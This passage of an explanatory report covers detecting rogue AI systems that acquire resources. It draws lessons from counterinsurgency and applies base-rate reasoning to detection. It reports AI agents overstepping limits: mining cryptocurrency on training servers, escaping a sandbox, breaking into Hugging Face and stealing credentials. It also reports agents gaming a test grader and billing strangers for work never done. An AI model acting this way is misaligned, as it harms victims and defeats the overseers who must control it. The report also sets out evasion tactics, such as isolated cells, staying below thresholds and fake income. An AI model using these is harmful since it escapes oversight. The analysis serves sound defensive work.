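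Others have given the secret operations more credit. According to The Nation's *The Secret Behind the Surge*, the journalist Bob Woodward thought they were "very possibly" the biggest factor in reducing the violence. JIEDDO's support for targeting contributed to the killing or capture of 691 "high-value terrorists" in 18 months, but Shell finds it difficult to separate the effect of this support from that of the extra troops and the Awakening.

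### Does removing leaders work?

Rex Rivolo, an analyst at the US headquarters in Baghdad, reached the opposite conclusion from the task force and told commanders that targeting insurgent leaders was counterproductive. He listed 200 local leaders whom US forces had killed or captured between June and October 2007, and counted attacks near each one's base before and after. In the 30 days after, attacks rose by 40% within three kilometers of the base and by 20% within five. Successors took over at once, and they were usually younger and more aggressive.

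The study is secret, and the public knows of it through the journalist Andrew Cockburn, who described it in *The Kingpin Strategy* (American Empire Project, 2015). His later essay, *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy* (2026), gives the sample as several hundred killings rather than 200 killings and captures. Neither account mentions a comparison with places where a leader got away. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the removals caused the rise or whether US forces were hunting leaders where fighting was already increasing. IED attacks across Iraq began falling steeply in June 2007, the month Rivolo's sample begins. Both findings could be right if each removal provoked a burst of local revenge while many removals together weakened the network.

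McChrystal and Rivolo both describe the replacements as younger, but McChrystal saw their inexperience as a success, while Rivolo counted the attacks they launched to prove themselves.

Academic studies of leadership removal use larger samples and also disagree:

- Jenna Jordan (2009) examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004. In the conclusion, which Schneier, in *The Effectiveness of Political Assassinations*, quotes, Jordan finds that removal was effective 17% of the time, and that groups that lost leaders declined less often than groups that did not. Results were worst against large, old, religious and separatist groups.
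- Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work*, compared successful attempts on insurgent leaders with failed ones, using 118 attempts. After a success, governments were more likely to win, campaigns tended to end sooner, and attacks were more likely to fall.
- Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost a leader were significantly more likely to come to an end. The effect was greatest in a group's early years and faded as the group aged.

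The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Governments put the most effort into hunting the leaders of strong, durable groups, so a comparison with groups they left alone may make removal look less effective than it is. Johnston's design handles this better because every case involved an attempt to remove the leader, and success often depended on luck. The studies also measured different outcomes. Jordan measured decline soon after the removal, Price measured whether the group ended at any later time, and Johnston measured the course of a whole war. Jordan and Price agree that young groups are more fragile. A later book by Jordan, the subject of the roundtable *No Silver Bullets*, covers more than 1,000 removals in 180 groups and attributes resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology, which keep a group going whoever leads it.

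Constant surveillance may matter as much as the removals. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore found that the US drone program in Pakistan's tribal areas coincided with nine to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had previously suffered about 21. The damage done by the strikes was too small to explain the whole drop, and they attribute much of it to fear, because insurgents who expected a strike took precautions that disrupted their own operations. Islamic State reacted more brutally after US drone strikes killed several of its senior figures in early 2016. It hunted for informers and executed at least 43 alleged spies in three months, according to ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague.

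### Cutting off the money

The evidence that cutting off money reduces attacks is weaker than the evidence on raids, although the joint doctrine recommends it and money looks like the easiest prerequisite to target without violence. Nobody needs a large bank transfer to build a bomb that costs a few hundred dollars, and Shell notes that IEDs became cheaper even though the military tried to control access to their components.

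A network has to pay for more than bomb materials, however. *An Economic Analysis of the Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010), a study of captured account books by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that mounting attacks in Anbar province cost the group far more than the materials, so it needed large and regular revenue. It raised the money within the province through theft, extortion and black-market sales, and had enough left over to send some elsewhere. Freezing foreign bank accounts would have missed most of this income, and the checks that banks run on their customers work only on money that passes through banks. Troops could cut off this income by capturing the people who collected it, so fighting terrorist finance in Iraq depended partly on raids.

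### When it worked and how it failed

Attacking the network seems to have worked best when the attackers had good intelligence, acted on it fast and hit many parts of the network in the same period. It also needed targets who took a long time to replace. Trebbi and colleagues found indirect evidence of how much skilled people matter. Nearly all full-time fighters, including the best bomb-makers, left Afghanistan in winter, and a smaller share of bombs exploded in those months. But intelligence and speed took a lot of resources. Watching one target around the clock tied up three aircraft, and units could not raid without leads.

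These campaigns failed most often because networks quickly replaced the people they lost. US forces killed Zarqawi in June 2006, and weekly attacks on coalition troops rose from 950 to 1,400 within three months, according to Brookings' *Why Killing Enemy Leaders Rarely Works*. Violence was already rising before his death, which may not have caused the increase but did not stop it.

Networks also splintered. In an earlier study, Rivolo examined cocaine prices during the US Drug Enforcement Administration's pursuit of the heads of the Colombian cartels. As Pablo Escobar's organization collapsed in late 1993, the US street price fell from roughly $80 to $60 a gram, which suggests that supply had grown. Rivolo attributed this to many smaller competitors replacing a few large cartels.

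Some of the violence moved to other methods and targets. As protection against roadside bombs improved, insurgents in Iraq turned to car bombs and suicide bombers. In Afghanistan, IED attacks on Afghan forces increased by 124% in 2012, the year those forces took over the lead from coalition troops. Shell concludes that the coalition had shifted the risk to its allies rather than reduced it.

Raids and strikes also killed bystanders. A US strike on al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan in January 2015 killed two of the group's hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Civilian deaths can reduce the public support that brings in informants, which damages the intelligence the method depends on. The Army came to think the doctrine had been too narrow. According to its 2017 manual, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Network Engagement*, attacking the network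 often led commanders to overlook friendly and neutral groups.

Even the campaign's best result was temporary. US commanders called what remained of al-Qaeda in Iraq the "irreducible minimum", too weak to threaten the state but still able to carry out occasional attacks. In 2010 the United States and Iraq killed or captured 26 more of its leaders, including the top two. American forces left at the end of 2011. The Iraqi government abandoned most of the tribesmen who had fought on its side, and some of them joined the insurgents. By 2014 the survivors had become Islamic State and captured Mosul, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 police in six days.

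### From insurgents to AI copies

An AI would not have the weakness that McChrystal's force exploited. Insurgents who lose a good bomb-maker have to find and train another, who is usually worse, whereas an AI can replace a lost copy with an equally skilled one by loading the same weights on another machine. Removing a leader would achieve little, because any copy could take over the role. The copies would also not need ideology or bureaucracy to keep them working toward the same ends, and they would need popular support only if they relied on human helpers.

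Whether removals shrink a network depends on its size and how fast it grows. Suppose 300 raids a month each remove one insurgent from a network that otherwise grows by a tenth every month. The network will shrink if it has fewer than 3,000 members, because it will then add fewer than 300 a month. Now suppose an AI doubles its copies every day and defenders remove ten copies a day, the same rate as the raids. The number of copies will fall only if the defenders start when there are fewer than ten.

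But copies can't double without machines to run on, and here the AI is worse off than the insurgents, who built bombs from fertilizer and old artillery shells that no government could keep from them. If an AI can find only 1,000 machines, it will stop growing once it fills them, however fast it can copy itself. The outcome then depends on whether defenders can take machines away faster than the AI finds them. This is the counter-resource strategy of the joint doctrine, though forces in Iraq never had such a good target for it. McChrystal said there was no "finite target set" of insurgent managers that the task force could know about. Advanced chips can at least be counted, although a list of chips does not show which of them a rogue AI is using.

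Copies of an AI start out identical, so investigators who seize one could study its behavior in repeated tests and use what they learn to recognize the others, at least until the copies train themselves further and diverge. This makes a seized copy a better source of intelligence than most human prisoners, who differ from one another and may know only their own cell. However, a copy that knows it is in custody may mislead its captors. Defenders would want to preserve a copy and its records before wiping the machine, for the same reason that soldiers preferred capturing fighters to killing them.

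Soldiers who wait to see whom an insurgent visits risk losing one man, but defenders against a rogue AI could not safely wait that way. The surveillance that led to Zarqawi took 600 hours, or 25 days of continuous flight for one aircraft. In that time, an AI that can gain resources within hours, as Bollinger and colleagues expect, could spread far beyond the machines under watch. Defenders might do better to aim for the result seen in Pakistan. If an AI believes that someone is watching purchases of computing power, it may buy less and grow more slowly, even if nobody catches it. That would help defenders, but an AI that buys less would also be harder to find.

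Seizing a server creates no grieving relatives who might join the other side, so the revenge Rivolo described has no obvious equivalent. But a rogue AI may run on machines that also serve a hospital or a bank, and switching off the wrong ones would hurt innocent users and make the owners less willing to cooperate next time.

The analogy is weakest on what counts as success. Iraq could tolerate 200 violent incidents a week, and the remnant of al-Qaeda needed about four years to recover, as well as help from a sectarian government's mistakes. A single surviving copy of an AI would need only machines to start again.

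## Detecting unexplained resource acquisition

Defenders cannot take machines away from a rogue AI until they know which machines it is using. One way to find out is to look for computing time, credentials, accounts and network connections beyond what people have given it.

### From an inventory to a decision

Detection of this kind takes five steps:

1. **Record.** The operator lists what each AI system should have, including its chips, its accounts, the outside addresses it may contact and the person responsible for it.
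2. **Compare.** Software checks what the system actually uses against the list.
3. **Alert.** If the mismatch is large or strange enough, the software notifies a person.
4. **Investigate.** That person looks for an innocent explanation, such as a project that nobody registered.
5. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so lets the system run, restricts it or stops it.

The list is hard to keep. Unless each system has its own credentials, the comparison may reveal a problem but not which system is responsible. Before its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI let many research jobs share one credential for an internal server. Its technical report on the incident also shows how easily staff can miss a copy of a model. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the family of models behind the breach was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version,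 which had been handling little traffic.

If stopping a system after an alert costs C and failing to stop a rogue one costs L, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability that the alert is real exceeds C/L. If interrupting a test costs $50,000 and a breach would cost $50 million, the threshold is one in a thousand. Staff who demand strong evidence before interrupting such a test are setting the threshold far too high, although acting on every alert would cost more if false alarms were frequent.

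### Who can see what

No single organization sees all the signals.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model's written reasoning, its actions, and accounts and traffic in the developer's own data centers | Copies running on other people's machines |
| Company selling access to a model | Each request to the model, and the account behind it | What the agent does with the answers |
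| Cloud provider | Rented chips, bills and network traffic | The purpose of the work |
| Organization using an agent | Files and programs on its own machines | The same agent's behavior at other organizations |
| Bank or payment company | Who paid whom, and how much | What the purchased computers are doing |
| Public | Internet address records, public code, leaked keys and incident reports | Almost everything inside private systems |

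Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces an agent leaves into three groups by how hard they are to obtain. Open traces are in sources anyone can search. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or network. Closed traces, which are the most informative, require the owner's cooperation, legal powers or physical access to the machine. An investigator they interviewed, who works with public sources, thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and considered regulation the only realistic way to get it.

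How much an outsider can see also depends on where the agent runs. If a company runs its own agent in the cloud, outsiders see almost nothing unless something leaks. If a software vendor builds an agent into a product, the vendor can compare the agent's behavior across all its clients, but each client sees only part of its own activity. An agent that works on a local computer but calls a commercial model over the internet sends out a request at every step of its reasoning. An agent that runs a downloaded model entirely on local hardware leaves almost no outside trace, except perhaps a report from someone who dealt with it.

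Bollinger and colleagues put most weight on the requests to commercial models. A cybersecurity director told them that watching traffic to the companies that run these models was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that a frontier model needs at least eight to 16 advanced chips, and some designs need 72 or more, so few organizations can run one and most agents have to send their requests to them. But legitimate software makes the same requests in enormous numbers, so an observer would notice only unusual volumes or timing.

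This method works against an agent that borrows someone else's model, but not against one that has copied its own weights to servers it controls. Hugging Face showed that running a capable model privately is practical when it investigated the July break-in using GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. A rogue AI with enough stolen servers could do the same and never contact a commercial model provider. The cloud company that owned the servers would be better placed to notice.

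Public sources are more useful for studying how AI systems behave in general than for finding a particular rogue one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users posted between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first. Such reports can show that a model is prone to acquiring things it should not have, but they provide little information about where it is running. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

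They also heard doubts about software that flags anything unusual. "We never really succeeded at that," said a security engineer who had worked on detection. Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better in practice. A novel AI might not match any of these descriptions, but security staff are familiar with stolen computing time and unauthorized connections, whether a person or a program is responsible.

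### Why growth raises exposure

An AI that acquires more servers gives defenders more chances to find one. Suppose an AI runs on N servers, and defenders find each one at a constant rate h, independently of the others. In a short interval dt, the chance that they find none is 1 − hN dt. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals up to time t gives the probability that the AI is still hidden:

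exp(−hNt)

If defenders have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any given server each day, an AI on ten servers has a 74% chance of staying hidden for 30 days. Defenders take 100 days on average to find the first server. With 1,000 servers, the average falls to one day, and the AI's chance of staying hidden for 30 days is practically zero.

The calculation changes if the network is still growing, because what counts is the total number of server-days. An AI that starts with one server and doubles its number every d days uses about 1.44 × N × d server-days on the way to N servers. Its chance of reaching that size unseen is therefore about

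exp(−1.44 × hNd)

| Time to double | Chance of reaching 1,000 servers unseen |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.004% |
| One day | 24% |
| One hour | 94% |

A larger network of servers is easier to find, but one that grows faster is exposed for less time before it reaches a given size. An AI that acquires machines slowly has to stay small to remain hidden, but one that acquires them quickly may get all the machines it needs and finish using them before anyone finds the first. If the network grew a thousand times faster, defenders would have to find servers a thousand times faster to compensate.

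The formula gives the time of the first discovery, but how much of the network that discovery exposes depends on how the AI has organized it. If every server holds the addresses of the others, finding one exposes them all. With 1,000 servers and the same h, such a network has less than a 0.1% chance of staying hidden for a week.

Now suppose the AI divides its servers into ten isolated cells of 100, so that finding one server exposes only its own cell. Each cell has a 50% chance of lasting the week, and the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. Even after 30 days it is 40%, and a surviving cell could grow again. In general, with k equal cells, the chance that at least one survives is

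1 − [1 − exp(−hNt/k)]^k

Splitting the network into isolated cells does not delay the first discovery, which tells defenders that a rogue AI exists. They then have to find the other cells, but what they learn from the copies in the first one may help. If that raised h tenfold, a remaining cell of 100 servers would last one day on average instead of ten. Isolation also limits the AI, because cells that never communicate cannot share what they learn or combine their servers for one large task.

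No one knows the value of h, and it would vary between servers. An AI that could tell which machines people neglected would choose those, so adding more of them might hardly increase its risk of being found. The formula also assumes that whoever finds a server recognizes the problem and acts. In the recorded cases, people's failure to do so caused more trouble than the sensors did.

### Mining on the training servers

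*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks, trained on Alibaba's cloud. During the work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their records of the agent's activity. They found that the suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and they could see in the logs that the agent had started the actions behind it. In one case it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It had also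 used some of its chips to mine cryptocurrency.

Nobody had asked the AI to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The developers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and can also encourage unintended behavior. They do not present it as a deliberate attempt to escape. It is a clear enough case of an AI taking resources without permission, but it is weak evidence about how an AI with a long-term plan would behave.

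A simple count of chips might have missed the mining, because the agent was using chips that its developers had already assigned to the training run. Network traffic revealed it instead. An inventory therefore has to cover what a system uses its resources for, as well as how much it uses. The cloud provider could tell from its firewall that something was wrong with the servers, but the developers' logs were needed to identify the agent as the cause. If the AI had belonged to an outside customer, the provider would have needed that customer's cooperation to trace the mining to it.

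### What METR found inside four developers

ROME's developers did not know they had anything to look for. METR considered what would happen once a company did know, in an assessment of rogue deployments inside four AI companies that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

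METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. The best models also needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power, but agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits.

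One of METR's researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes that with access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. An AI that has to write its plans where a monitor can read them is easier to catch than a human intruder. Defenders would lose this advantage if future models could plan without writing anything down.

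METR acknowledges that the companies could remove information or withdraw without public notice, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. The bigger limitation for detection is that METR's conclusion depends on "active investigation", so it is reassuring only if something prompts a company to investigate and the company stops the agents once it finds them. OpenAI's experience a few months later tested both conditions.

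### The alerts and decisions at OpenAI

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. One test, ExploitGym, measured whether they could find and use security flaws. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began leaving notes for one another there. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on this improvised message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR and Redwood, they mainly aimed to learn how the test's automatic grader worked so they could trick it.

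| Date in 2026 | What people or sensors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board in June |
| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search of the network for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
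| July 5 | Monitoring reported that the package server had failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's security systems flagged an intrusion | Its staff cut off the intruder |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
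| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity involving account permissions | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials that OpenAI recovered matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible |

On June 27, the tool gave an alert, and the responders found the right cause. They saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff still decided to let the run continue, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

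The agents triggered the July 5 alert by using the package server so heavily that it stopped working, which fits the argument that growth raises exposure. While repairing the server, responders found an account that no human had authorized. Agents had created accounts with administrator powers on June 26, nine days before the alert. A daily check of the server's accounts against the people entitled to them could have revealed the problem before the outage.

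OpenAI then closed the flaw that the agents had used, withdrew the shared credential from new research jobs and told the server's manufacturer about the flaw. These repairs addressed specific routes, and by the first minutes of July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had reached the internet again. They soon found a new way to leave one another messages. Responders had identified the agents' message board on June 27, but their findings did not reach the people deciding whether to run the agents again. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its importance.

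OpenAI's sensors also missed the most serious part, so slow decisions are only part of the explanation. Forlini reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened, and judges its monitoring inadequate. The July 19 alert concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents with the breach.

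Hugging Face did better. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the activity lasted from early on July 9 until the afternoon of July 13, and ended after the security team cut network access. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the breach, writes for the security training organization SANS that each of the agents' early probes was too weak on its own to cross the threshold for escalation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a language model to sort its security signals and discovered the intrusion by correlating them.

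Weak signals can add up. If an intruder is only 10% more likely than a legitimate user to produce a certain kind of probe, one probe is almost no evidence of an intruder, but a hundred independent ones multiply the odds of an intruder by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Real probes are seldom independent, so the true gain would be smaller, but a system that judges each probe separately gets none of it. Hugging Face's success also partly answers the engineer who had never seen general anomaly detection succeed, since language models may be better at sorting anomalies than the older tools were.

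Its investigators also used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because a rogue AI would have no reason to limit itself to working hours. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, as did much of the break-in at Hugging Face, though neither company attributes its delays to the weekend.

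On July 19, OpenAI's tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and created another administrator account. Once OpenAI's staff began investigating, they quickly found an outside storage account that the agents had been using, which contained credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. A single discovery had exposed much of the operation within about a day, as one would expect from the formula for a connected network. Agents working in isolated cells, each with its own storage, would have left investigators much less evidence to follow.

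OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on duty on June 27 would have had to pause the run, because they had already confirmed the alert was real. Lee recommends that every agent have a named human owner, and that companies decide in advance who may shut it down. He also recommends planting fake credentials, which no legitimate user has any reason to touch.

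OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done and what to look for. The agents altered records to deceive the automatic grader, but OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people, which would have made them harder to catch. Even so, 22 days passed between the June 27 alert and the decision to stop them.

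## Telling a rogue AI from legitimate automated business

OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare what happened on their machines with what they had approved, but a bank or cloud company has no list of approved activity for its customers. More and more of those customers are AI agents that rent servers, open accounts, trade and pay for services around the clock because their owners want them to. A rogue AI gathering resources for itself would do much the same.

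### How much business agents do

Writing for Cloudflare, whose network handles over a fifth of the web, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that machines produced more than half of internet traffic in 2026. They call this agent traffic, but it includes every kind of bot. In 2025, AI bots made only 4.2% of requests for web pages and other bots made about half, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*.

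Payments are only slightly easier to attribute. Under a protocol called x402, a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program sends a signed authorization that an intermediary settles on a public blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that programs had made only about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 on Base, a blockchain started by the Coinbase exchange. A little over a year later, the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

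AI agents probably made only a small share of x402 payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted $52.7 million in these payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Of that, $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) looked like the work of agents. The range is wide because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge treated varied prices as a sign of an agent, so an agent that kept buying one service would be mistaken for a script.

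Market activity also varies widely from week to week. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* recorded 699,380 payments in one week of November 2026 and 459,116 in the next, and a single service accounted for more than two-thirds of the second week's payments. An alarm triggered by jumps in activity would go off constantly.

Some developers openly build agents that are meant to support themselves financially. COAI Research's *Position* describes Automaton, an open-source agent that sets up its own wallet, earns money and starts "child" agents, under the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its creator, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands of agents were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026).

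According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such an agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least covers what it pays for models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It can survive shutdowns if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

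Agents have done worse in tests with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran a small phone-app company for 24 hours. It started with $350 and 61 users, and finished with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers for $12,431, most of it for work that one model had never done. Newer models may earn more.

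These agents had their operators' permission to run the businesses, and the operators could stop them at any time. But a bank watching the accounts would have had more reason to suspect them than to suspect a rogue AI doing honest freelance work.

### Why most alerts would be false

Base has counted more than 480,000 agents using x402, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Suppose that companies eventually hold 20 million agent accounts, that rogue AIs control 200 of them, and that a detector flags 95% of the rogue accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 190 rogue accounts and about 20,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real.

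The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything screened. Here it is one in 100,000. If b is the base rate, d the share of rogue accounts that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

A detector that caught all 200 rogue accounts would barely change the result. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

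Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion but also flags one innocent event in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. If it flags one innocent event in 100,000, two-thirds are real. At that lower rate, a detector that catches just 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms, so the share of real alarms depends far more on false positives than on misses.

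Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 while still catching most intrusions, and thought that staff would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. Axelsson added that security specialists had long known that the best time to get around a burglar alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms. A detector of rogue accounts has the advantage that it can judge months of activity instead of single events. But if it tests every account daily and makes new mistakes each time, it will produce 20,000 false alerts a day.

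A second signal that was equally good and independent of the first would flag about 180 of the 190 rogue accounts and only 20 of the 20,000 innocent ones, so 90% of the accounts flagged by both would be rogue. But real signals often have a common cause. A fast-growing start-up, for example, may both rent servers at odd hours and spend more than it earns. If the second signal flagged one in ten of the innocent accounts that the first had flagged, 2,000 would remain, and only 8% of the accounts flagged by both would be rogue.

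A detector can be useful even if 99% of its flags are wrong, as long as the response is cheap. The rule for stopping a suspect system compares the harm from a mistaken stop with the harm from a missed rogue. By that rule, a $10 identity check on every flagged account is worthwhile if each rogue account would otherwise do more than about $1,060 of damage. Freezing all 20,000 accounts might also pass this test, given the damage a takeover would do, but the owners would not tolerate it for long.

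*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that wait before responding, as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting lets more evidence build up, but an AI that doubles its servers every day would have eight times as many after a three-day wait.

Some of the 20,000 accounts wrongly flagged as rogue AIs would belong to fraudsters and spammers, who also use false names and stolen cards. A company that investigated the alerts would catch some of them, so companies have a reason to pay for detectors even if they never expect to find a rogue AI.

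### Signs that might set a rogue AI apart

Bayes' theorem also gives each warning sign a score, which is the share of rogue accounts that show it divided by the share of legitimate accounts that show it. The detector in the example scores 950 (95% divided by 0.1%). With one rogue account for every 100,000 legitimate ones, the scores of independent signs must multiply to 100,000 before an account is as likely to be rogue as not.

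Many signs that sound suspicious score close to 1, where 1 means no evidence. In late 2025, half of new x402 wallets waited 73 days or more between their first deposit and their first payment, so one that spent within minutes would have stood out. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was 18 minutes, and about two-thirds of new wallets spent within an hour. Even if every rogue AI spent within an hour, that sign would now score only 1.5. Bollinger and colleagues also give a low score to continuous, inhumanly fast activity.

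Bitquery separates people from agents partly by payment size, because people usually move dollars and agents move fractions of a cent. A rogue AI could pass for a person by making larger payments.

Five other signs are more promising, but an AI could hide each of them at some cost, and some legitimate accounts show them too.

| Sign | What hiding it would cost the AI | Legitimate accounts that also show it |
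|---|---|---|
| No accountable owner | The price of a stolen identity or a willing person | Abandoned agents, and agents designed to own themselves |
| No believable purpose | Very little, since an AI can write a business plan and build a website | Experiments and secretive new products |
| Spending that does not match income | Slower growth, or fees on fake sales to itself | Start-ups living on investors' money |
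| Profits that all go into more copies | Slower growth, or payments to a pretend owner | Expanding cloud businesses, and agents like Automaton |
| Concealed ownership | A false owner who can survive questioning | Firms that use nominees, and people who want privacy |

**Ownership.** Lack of an owner is at present one of the worst signs of a rogue AI, though it ought to be the best. Hodge notes that public registries let people declare that they own an agent, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. If more than half of legitimate agents have no declared owner, that sign scores less than 2. Some designers don't want agents tied to an owner. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents with their own wallets and with identities "independent of any human operator".

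An agent can also lose its owner without escaping. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical engineer who gives a coding agent $50, tells it to do freelance jobs, and walks away. A company may reasonably refuse to serve such an agent, whether or not it is rogue, because nobody would be accountable for any harm it did. If enough companies adopted that rule, fewer legitimate agents would lack an owner, so lacking one would be a stronger sign that an agent is rogue.

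False information about an owner is stronger evidence than missing information. Many honest people leave a form blank, but far fewer submit forged documents or name a director who has never heard of the company.

**Income and growth.** An AI that spends only what it earns has to grow slowly. Suppose each copy earns $90 a day and costs $75 to run, which is what Bollinger and colleagues estimate for a highly active agent. If starting another copy costs $150, each copy can save enough in ten days, so the number of copies doubles in that time. An AI on stolen servers might double every day. By the formula for the chance of growing unseen, the self-funded AI would have to be ten times harder to find on each server to have the same chance of reaching 1,000 servers. Honest business might well make it that hard to find, since there would be no victims to complain.

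The AI could instead fake the income by moving money between its own accounts and recording the transfers as sales. Investigators can look for circular transfers, but Hodge's screens suggest that self-payment is already common on x402, so finding it would be weak evidence of a rogue AI.

Where the profits go may be a better clue. In most businesses, somebody eventually takes money out. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or hand over part of their surplus, since developers have more reason to build agents that pay them. An account that grows for months without paying any person would look odd. The AI could hide this by paying a pretend owner, but it would then have less to spend on servers.

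**Purpose and quality of work.** The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had more confidence in two signs from an agent's output: doing far more than the task requires, and showing skill out of proportion to the goal, such as a sophisticated cyberattack in pursuit of something trivial. An AI could hide both by doing worse work, though it might then earn less. Companies also use very capable models for trivial jobs, so skill alone is weak evidence. Unexpected copying from one machine to another is stronger evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues consider it hard to detect from outside without regulatory access.

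### Fixed thresholds

A company that relies on such signs has to set a limit for each one. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that fixed limits invite behavior just below them. For example, an agent that knows what rate of transactions triggers an automatic halt will slow down just enough to avoid it. They recommend changing the triggers and hiding them from participants, as in a financial audit.

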